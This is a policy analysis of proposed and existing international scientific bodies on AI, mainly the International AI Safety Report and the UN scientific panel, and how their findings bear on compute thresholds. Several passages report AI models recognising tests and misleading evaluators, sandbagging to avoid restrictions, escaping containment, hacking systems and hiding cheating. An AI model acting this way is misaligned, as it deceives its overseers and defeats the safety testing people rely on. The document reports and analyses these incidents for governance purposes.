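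The last proposal leaves governments out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the Safety Report gathers evidence well but that nobody runs a process for AI researchers to reach agreement. The paper would give that task to NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. One of the paper's two suggested topics is how to design thresholds, including whether to base them on compute.

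| Body | Role of governments | Subject | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, for comparison | Set the scope and approve the summary by consensus | Climate change | Five to eight years |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Members, with a buffer between them and the experts | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Not specified |
| International Panel on AI Safety | Receive the findings | Safety and security | Regular |
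| Carnegie paper's UN report | Help to write and approve it | Wide range of risks and benefits | Several years |
| Carnegie paper's independent report | Endorse the questions at most | Risks of advanced AI | At least yearly |
| Oxford plan | Amend and approve the report by two-thirds vote | Risks, social impacts, access and development | Yearly, with working-group reports every six months |
| NeurIPS | None | Technical questions that matter for policy | Yearly session |

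### Who has the last word on the text?

The best reason to let governments approve a report is that they learn from doing it. Officials who comment on drafts have to read the science and work out a national position, and Hughes finds that this gives them a sense of ownership of the result. De Pryck calls approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing among policymakers. But approval takes time and often makes the report less clear. Pouget and colleagues think political pressure is especially likely to affect forecasts and estimates of likelihood, which are the parts of an AI report a regulator would most want.

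Morse and colleagues try to limit the damage by replacing consensus with votes. If all 40 states on their council voted, 27 could amend the experts' draft. A state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote but could not hold up the report. They chose this rule because a yearly report leaves no time for IPCC-style negotiation.

This prevents a single government from blocking agreement, but it weakens a safeguard. IPCC authors can resist a change that does not fit the evidence, whereas under the Oxford plan 27 governments could overrule the experts. If the draft said that current models give real help to people trying to make biological weapons, one government could not remove the sentence, as it might hope to in the IPCC, but 27 could replace it with something vaguer. Fourteen governments could also block approval of the whole report.

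Voting would not make the outvoted governments use the report either. More than 400 experts took part in an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected its conclusions. An AI report would face a similar problem if the United States or China rejected it, since most of the largest developers are in those two countries.

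### How broad, and how often?

A panel that covers only safety can work faster and in more depth. Suleyman, Schmidt and their co-signatories wanted this focus, with other bodies handling other AI questions. But many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues include China and France among them. Governments with little interest in safety have little reason to act on a report about it. A broader report gives them a reason to take part, but it also creates many more points of disagreement.

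The IPCC's pace would be too slow for AI. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow more than 15,000-fold during a six-year cycle. The Oxford plan calls for yearly and six-monthly reports, plus short ones on urgent topics. Its working groups would meet every two weeks, which would be demanding for experts with full-time jobs elsewhere.

Updates could also follow events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. The participants generally agreed that a fixed calendar was not enough, and that a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption should each prompt a revision. The ozone treaty combines the two approaches to some extent, with an assessment at least every four years and special reports whenever the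 parties ask. For AI, a yearly report with extra ones after major events would be a reasonable equivalent. Somebody would still have to decide which events count, and a government or company that expected an unwelcome finding would prefer to wait for the next regular report.

### What companies do not publish

The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed research. Much of the most useful information about AI is in companies' internal test results, usage records and training logs, which never go through peer review. A panel that relied on published papers could not even determine the size of the largest training run.

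The proposals offer several ways around this:

- Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to.
- Pouget and colleagues suggested intermediaries, perhaps the national AI safety institutes, that would collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it on.
- Morse and colleagues would set up an industry council to advise the experts, and allow up to three people with industry or civil-society ties in each working group. The main committee would have no members with current ties to companies or governments.
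- The participants in the 2026 workshop favoured disclosure in tiers, with general findings for the public and the details of dangerous scenarios for trusted technical bodies only.

The ozone treaty's technology panel gets technical knowledge directly from industry engineers. The Oxford plan bars current industry employees from its main committee, which protects the report's reputation but keeps out many of the people who have seen the newest models.

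Most of these schemes depend on companies' goodwill. A company has little to gain by volunteering evidence that its model is dangerous, and it may face lawsuits if it does. The workshop participants therefore wanted legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. They pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which arose because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. Legal protection removes one reason for silence, but a company that still preferred to say nothing would have to be required to report, which Pouget and colleagues mention as a possibility. An international panel could not impose that requirement itself, so it would need national laws to do so.

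### Is there enough agreement to report?

For one recent IPCC report, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers on climate change. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, and that a panel would have no established discipline to protect it from political interests. More research has appeared since, but Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers still cannot check a model of an AI catastrophe against past ones, because there have been none. They also find no agreement on which methods of risk modelling are best.

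Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure. In his example, experts dispute how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights, but they broadly agree that they should estimate the extra risk compared with what people could already do.

This works well for questions where researchers can run tests and compare results, such as how much compute is needed to match an older model. It works less well for how likely AI is to escape human control, because more measurement may not lead experts to agree soon. A panel that had to update thresholds could still do useful work on the testable questions without settling how likely loss of control is.

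Another worry is that consensus favours cautious findings. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that the IPCC's need for agreement had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected an AI body to face the same pressure from governments and developers. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, concedes that experts agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify, and that extreme possibilities may therefore get less attention than they deserve. In AI, experts disagree most about those extremes.

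A panel can reduce this bias while still seeking agreement. The IPCC attaches standard terms for confidence to its findings, the ozone technology panel has to report minority views, and the Oxford plan calls for its experts to include every credible position. If most members of an AI panel thought a danger unlikely and a quarter thought it probable, a regulator would learn more from that split than from a sentence they could all accept. But none of these measures helps if governments can later remove the minority's view from the summary ministers read.

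### Does an assessment lead to action?

A panel could publish excellent reports without changing policy. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but had the minutes state that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Later that year, at the UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. In a smaller example, the EU has still not changed its compute threshold after experts and governments urged it to.

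The best reply also comes from the IPCC's history. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they concluded two years later. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on such problems, but accept that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. This fits the climate case, where governments still had to negotiate new commitments after the scientific findings were available. The delay between a finding and a decision matters more if a panel is meant to keep existing limits up to date, and an IPCC-style body has no way to shorten it.

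A United Nations University policy brief gives a reason to be cautious about connecting an AI panel more closely to those who set the rules. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that experts are more credible when their work is separate from regulation, because it is better protected from political pressure. Their main example is a UN committee that has assessed the effects of radiation since the 1950s. It sets no standards, but other bodies use its findings to write theirs. Velasco and her colleagues approve of the decision to give the UN's AI panel, created in August 2025, independent experts who make no policy recommendations. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, so she has a professional interest in that panel's success.

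Pouget and colleagues observe that the radiation committee works in a fairly stable science and stays out of economic questions. An AI panel could do neither, so the committee is a favourable example. The brief also lists as a drawback that the committee depends on others to act.

The ozone treaty keeps the separation that the brief recommends, with panels assessing and governments deciding. The argument counts against letting experts set limits, but not against sending their reports to a meeting that can change those limits. It does suggest that such a panel would need strong protection from political pressure. Hughes finds that as the IPCC became more important to the climate negotiations, the politics of those negotiations entered every part of its work. If an AI panel's estimate could lower a threshold in dozens of countries within months, governments and companies would have a strong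 reason to try to influence the estimate before the panel published it.

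## What has the International AI Safety Report done?

The International AI Safety Report has published more than any other attempt to build an IPCC for AI: an interim report, two full reports and two short updates since May 2024. Governments nominate advisers to it but cannot change its wording, and no government has to act on its findings.

### A commission from one government

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 countries agreed to support an international report on the abilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. The IPCC inspired the report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

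The British government supports the work through a secretariat in its AI Security Institute. It has agreed to continue until the participating countries find a "suitable long-term international home" (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). They had not found one by the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which lists nine secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila.

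### Who decides the text

The 2026 edition has 33 writers besides Bengio. Outside specialists comment on early chapter drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel of government nominees, to senior advisers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

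Governments have chosen people from very different backgrounds for the panel. The UK government's July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* includes a Chinese professor, Sony's chief technology officer, Canada's chief science adviser and an official from the European AI Office. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries.

Governments can comment on the International AI Safety Report, but the writers can reject their comments. A government cannot delay the report over a sentence it dislikes, as it could with an IPCC report. This makes the report faster to produce and harder to weaken, but no government has committed itself to the findings. Each edition includes a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

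The International AI Safety Report records disagreement among experts. One example is loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 edition reports that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. It does not give the number of experts who hold each view. Rishi Bommasani, one of its writers, proposed surveying researchers to measure that kind of split.

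The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Many of its chapters end with a section on challenges for policymakers, which sets out a choice, such as whether to restrict open biological AI tools or support them for medical research, without recommending either option. Some passages come close to advice, such as a heading in the 2026 summary which states that layering several safeguards "offers more robust risk management". But the report would not go as far as advising the European Commission to raise or lower its compute threshold.

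### Five publications in 21 months

| Edition | Date | Countries with a place on the panel | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 | First survey of abilities and risks, for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 30 | Wide range of risks, for the Paris summit |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 30 | New abilities and their effect on risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 30 | Safeguards, company policies and new government rules |
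| Second full report | February 2026 | 29 | Risks at the frontier, for the India summit |

According to Bengio's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts worked on the first full report. More than 100 contributed to the second, which added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to much faster progress. Pouget and colleagues expected political pressure to damage forecasts more than any other part of an AI report, so it helped that the writers didn't need government approval.

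The United States is the country missing from the panel in 2026. Its nominee in July 2025 was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed in February that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It is unclear whether the Trump administration objected to the content or was just pulling out of another international arrangement. China stayed on the panel throughout.

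The American withdrawal did not hold up the report, because panel members have no vote on the text. But it means no US official's job now includes promoting the findings in Washington, which matters because most of the leading developers are American.

### Help with biological weapons

The report's wording on biological weapons became firmer within a few months. The best evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and with only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small, and newer models soon made them outdated.

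Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but called the evidence limited and contested. By February 2026 they cited an uplift study in which models without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" with tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon. They also reported that leading models matched or beat experts on many relevant knowledge tests. They remained unsure how much the danger had grown in practice, because a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill.

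This change seems to have come mostly from the writers reassessing evidence they already had. Both editions cite the same study, in which a model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The uplift study was in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, a source that the October update had already used. The key findings have no standard confidence terms like the IPCC's, so an official comparing the two editions could easily mistake a change of emphasis for new evidence.

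Better evidence is also hard to get. A realistic uplift study might break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons, so researchers test people on harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments often classify what they know. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and the Safety Report marks their publications with an asterisk in its references.

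### Models that recognise a test

The second change is about whether safety tests still work. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a "small number of studies", mostly in laboratories, in which models had worked out that they were being tested and misled their evaluators. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests", and listed the growing difficulty of testing before release among the year's main developments.

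One example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Evaluators asked it questions about dangerous subjects and told it that they might remove some of its abilities if it scored high. In its written reasoning, o3 considered whether to sabotage its answers to get deployed. In other experiments, models did score lower than usual after learning that good results would restrict their release.

If a capable model trained with little compute recognises a benchmark and underperforms on it, the model stays below both the EU's compute threshold and any added benchmark threshold. This weakens the case for adding benchmark scores to the compute threshold.

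The February edition found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, that researchers had seen only rudimentary versions of those abilities in laboratories, and that models which tried to get around oversight usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months later, two OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered answers to hide the cheating.

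These events do not contradict the report's main finding, since the companies were able to stop their agents. But the report's description of what models do outside the laboratory went out of date in less than six months.

### Does yearly reporting keep up?

In his foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with important changes happening within months and sometimes weeks.

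The October 2025 update shortened the delay between new developments and the report's coverage of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 in August. Anyone relying on the full reports would have read about both in February 2026, nine months after the Claude release and six months after GPT-5. The update cut those delays to about five months for Claude and two for GPT-5.

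It also corrected an outdated picture of AI capability. The January 2025 report was completed in late 2024. According to the October update, over the following year the length of software task that the best AI agents could complete half the time rose from 18 minutes of human work to more than two hours. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, compared with the 3.3-fold increase that the average trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, would have produced over the same period.

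The next edition, in February 2026, defined its headline figure differently. It said that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. The October figure was for tasks that agents finish half the time, so a quick reader comparing the two might wrongly conclude that agents had got worse. A regulator who wanted to tie a rule to this measure would need the same definition in every edition.

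The timing of the updates was also uneven. Nothing came out for almost nine months after January 2025, and then two updates and a full report appeared within about four months. No further edition or update appears to have followed by early December 2026. The evidence in the latest report dates from before December 2025, so it is at least a year old and predates all the incidents that Bengio described to the Security Council. Those incidents were an obvious occasion for a third update. The writers have a suitable format for one, but they choose when to use it, and no rule obliges them to publish after a major event.

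### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present the Safety Report as a way to help governments with the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to danger.

The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Developers don't publish everything they know, including what data they trained on and what went wrong during development. Some companies also have stronger models in-house than any they have released. A company that delays a release to do more tests may lose customers to one that does not, so companies have less reason to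 look for problems.

Biological weapons illustrate the dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that their models would help a novice develop such weapons, but they could not rule it out, and both added safeguards. That decision carried fairly little risk, because a company can loosen an unnecessary filter a month later. A legislature that passes a law on the same evidence may be unable to change it for years.

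The risk of acting early therefore depends partly on how easily the rule can change. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action may risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", but a rule that officials can revise within months is much less likely to become entrenched. For example, governments set the ozone treaty's first CFC limits before scientists had confirmed the cause of the Antarctic ozone losses, and could tighten them three years later.

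Adjustable rules are only a partial solution for AI. They make early action safer only if someone adjusts them, and the Commission has not changed the EU's compute threshold. Adjusting the rules later also can't fix every mistake. A government can tighten its rules on open-weight models after one proves dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Little to trace in law

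It is hard to find a law, a code of practice or an official decision that rests on the Safety Report. The documented uses mostly involve circulating it. Ministers launched the editions at summits, and a UK government letter shows that the British technology secretary sent the 2025 report to a parliamentary committee. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the report as information to support policymaking, as its writers intended, but does not name a policy that it supported.

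The compute thresholds now in law cannot have come from the report. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure a few days before the Bletchley summit, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, five months before the interim report. California, New York and South Korea later adopted 10^26.

The Second Key Update covers several newer rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, China's AI safety framework and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe what these rules require, judge that it is too early to know whether they work, and do not claim credit for any of them. The EU code and the Safety Report deal with many of the same dangers, but so do AI companies' own safety policies, and the overlap alone does not show which influenced which.

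The report has probably had some influence through the people involved in it. Bengio sits on the EU scientific panel, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the 2026 draft. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This warning is very close to the evidence dilemma, though Xinhua does not report where the panel got the idea.

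The report's lack of legal effect is not surprising, because the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report but not to discuss or respond to it. Its findings are not addressed to any particular body, even when they bear directly on a threshold. For example, the 2026 edition reports that gains in ability increasingly come after a model's initial training. This would be useful evidence for a review of the EU threshold, but the Commission has no duty to consider it.

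### Scope, authors and a permanent home

The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 report dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It therefore leaves out many of the harms that people already suffer from AI, and poorer countries have less reason to read it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made a mild version of this point in his foreword to the report, tying safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

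Bengio and colleagues reply that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other bodies, including the UN's panel, cover the wider effects. The narrower scope is an improvement for anyone who has to update a compute threshold, because the report now devotes more pages to what the newest models can do.

The report's authorship is also open to criticism. Nearly all the 2026 writers who list an institution work in Europe or North America. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in Beijing, is a rare exception. The advisers and panel members come from a much wider range of countries and include nominees from Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil, but they comment on the text and do not write it.

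Bengio's position is also awkward because he chairs a report that recommends no policies while campaigning for governments to act against what he told the Security Council was an unprecedented threat. As safeguards, the writers share control of the content, and industry and academic reviewers see the draft. The cautious February findings on loss of control suggest that his views did not dictate the text. A government that wanted to dismiss the report could still cite his campaigning.

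The Safety Report also has no permanent mandate. In January 2025 the UK government said that talks at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes would help decide who hosts the report in the long term. The UN has since set up its own panel instead of taking over the Safety Report, which still depends on British staff. A future British government could end the series by reassigning those staff.

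The temporary arrangement has had advantages. Pouget and colleagues found faults with every permanent host they considered, and most hosts would probably give member governments more say over the text. The writers have so far published full reports about a year apart, which is more often than the ozone treaty requires of its panels. But the ozone panels must report whether or not the host country's ministers are still interested, and no comparable rule requires a 2027 edition of the Safety Report.

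## What is the UN scientific panel on AI, and what can its findings change?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has a firmer basis than the Safety Report. A UN General Assembly resolution requires it to report every year and to present each report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN members. But neither the UN Panel nor the Dialogue can set or change limits on AI, and no government has to respond to the Panel's findings.

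### Where the idea came from

The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which began work in 2023, proposed the panel. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the body's members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international debate and concluded that the debate needed a common factual basis. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI. They took another eleven months to settle the details.

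One dispute was over how far governments should be able to steer the experts. Oweke describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide how the panel was run, and more say in nominating its members. The richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left most of them out.

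### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| Subject | What the resolution provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | One summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with thematic briefs when the experts think them necessary | Who reviews the drafts |
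| Members | 40 experts serving for three years in a personal capacity; at most two with the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | Whether they can serve again |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs | How members settle disagreements |
| Interests | Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and members must keep doing so | Whether the public sees the disclosures, and when a member must step aside |
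| Money | Support from existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors or the UN must make public | How much money there will be |
| Lifetime | The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews the Compact in 2027 | What happens if it decides nothing |

The UN Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report that models below the EU's compute threshold match those above it, but it could not tell the European Commission to lower the threshold. Its job is to analyse existing research. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives it no power to test models or demand data from companies.

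The resolution also limits the UN Panel to non-military matters. The experts take this to exclude autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse, though they discuss misuse by private groups. The line is hard to draw because the same model could help a terrorist or an army.

Only one paragraph calls for direct use of the findings. It encourages UN agencies to consider them when helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure, but contains no request to national regulators.

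### Forty members and an American objection

Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them to the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other 74 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote. The panel's members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

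The members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United States, China and Germany have two each.

The American delegate called the UN Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. Resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel and the Dialogue no power to dictate anything, so the objection is wrong as a description of what the Assembly created. It makes more sense as a worry about what the process could lead to. The resolution provides for talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, and Guterres opened the first Dialogue by calling for a global governance system. A government that does not want such a system has reason to oppose even mild steps towards one.

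The criticism about competence is weaker, because two UN agencies set up the IPCC, and independent experts, most of them computer scientists, write the UN Panel's reports.

The UN Panel may get less information because the US opposes it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An administration that supported the panel might share some of the results. Without US help, the panel has to rely on what companies publish or volunteer.

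### A first report in about three months

The UN Panel's experts first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to its July 2026 press release.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) arranged the findings in seven domains:

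- the science of AI and where it is going
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The experts rely mostly on benchmarks to assess AI capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The experts also cite a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

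The panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Tests offer limited reassurance because models may have memorised the answers or may detect that they are being tested, and because developers design most of the safety tests themselves. Some companies now hold back models that exceed a danger threshold, but each company sets its own threshold and no outsider verifies the result.

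The experts write that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, surroundings and users. This finding favours the EU's designation criteria, which cover autonomy and tools, over its 10^25 compute threshold.

At least one of the preliminary report's main ideas, that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", came from the Safety Report. The experts cite its 2026 edition.

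### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The 40 experts say their text reflects a broad consensus but that no member is expected to endorse every point. They list seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, its harm to the environment and whether governance measures work.

The experts consider AI's economic effects very uncertain. In cautious forecasts, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Relative employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent, but Danish data show almost no effect. The experts also write that AI is lowering the expertise a private group would need for biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

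Elsewhere, the report is much less clear about how likely an outcome is and how many Panel members agree. The executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and the warning could reflect the view of all 40 members or only a bare majority. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the UN Panel smoothed over disagreement it is supposed to document. They want standard terms for confidence, like those the IPCC uses, and an account of each competing view.

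They are right, and this matters particularly for regulators, because an official deciding whether to lower a threshold needs to know how likely the danger is. Three months was very little time to agree on a scale of confidence, but that excuse will not apply to the 2027 report.

### Advice without recommendations

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel still comes close to recommending policy in places. Its experts call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also suggest the UN as a promising host for permanent talks between governments, developers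 and scientists, though as a UN body the panel may have an interest in that conclusion.

They count more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary promises, and find them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely checked for real-world effect. Tucker and colleagues think this assessment undervalues rules already in operation, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They have a point, because a law may work even if no one has shown that it does. The UN Panel says it doesn't know how effective governance instruments are, and plans a brief on the subject. That brief could be more useful to anyone revising a threshold than another survey of capabilities.

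### Briefs between the yearly reports

In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the experts published their first thematic brief, on that incident. They conclude that three conditions for loss of control occurred together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. They blame poor cybersecurity first, but they are more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

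The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the brief does not predict severe loss of control. The brief also does not present uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

The experts released an advance, unedited version in time for the week when world leaders meet in New York, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The need for speed justifies less scrutiny when an incident is moving fast, provided that the next full report corrects any mistakes.

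A second brief, on building AI capacity, followed in November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports as its main finding that smaller countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented gains.

### Independent of whom?

Oweke's main argument is that people won't trust a scientific panel's findings if governments interfere too much, and won't use them if the experts are completely cut off from governments. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments adopts procedures that balance these risks. The UN Panel has no such meeting, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both devise the procedures and apply them. Oweke thinks the choices they make before the first full report will decide whether it carries authority.

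It is now partly clear how independent the panel is from governments. In July, Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether states would filter the panel's text as they do at the IPCC. The September press release says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the preliminary report says the experts had full discretion over its content.

Governments cannot delete a finding they dislike, but they can argue against renewing the panel. The General Assembly can decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Compact in 2027, a year and a half before the members' terms end. The experts will know this when they publish their first comprehensive report.

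The UN Panel is less independent of UN staff than some negotiators wanted. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, and preferred to draw on several agencies. Several agencies do contribute staff, but the head of that office coordinates them. As a safeguard, the people who help with drafting answer to the experts on substance and to the UN's university on administration.

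The panel's independence from companies is harder to judge. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution limits how many members can come from any one company, but it does not exclude company employees. The ozone treaty's technology panel does not exclude them either, but it has a code of conduct on conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The EU scientific panel already publishes its members' declarations, so doing the same would be an easy improvement for the UN panel.

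Tucker and colleagues also accuse the experts of warning about developers' self-assessments while relying on them. The preliminary report partly bears this out, since much of its account of AI's hacking abilities comes from Anthropic's publications about its own model, Mythos. But the experts also cite Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and reported fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. Mozilla's count of bugs in its own product is better evidence than a report from Anthropic, which sells the tool that found them.

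Another complaint, that the focus on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the interests of prominent members, is less convincing. Most of the seven domains concern other matters, and there are long passages on neglected languages, children and jobs. But the experts do not explain how they chose their priorities, so readers cannot rule the complaint out.

### Two days in Geneva

The co-chairs presented the findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations had five days to read about 40 pages of main text. Many had settled their priorities long before, during six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

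Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The meeting could not adopt rules. Under the resolution, it is a place to discuss cooperation and share experience, and its only required product is a summary by its two co-chairs, who are diplomats and not the experts' own co-chairs. The summary, published in September, stresses that countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it. This is very close to one of the UN Panel's main findings, and it is the clearest sign of a finding reaching a text from the Dialogue. But governments had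 been asking for capacity-building since before the experts published anything, so the similarity may have little to do with the experts' work.

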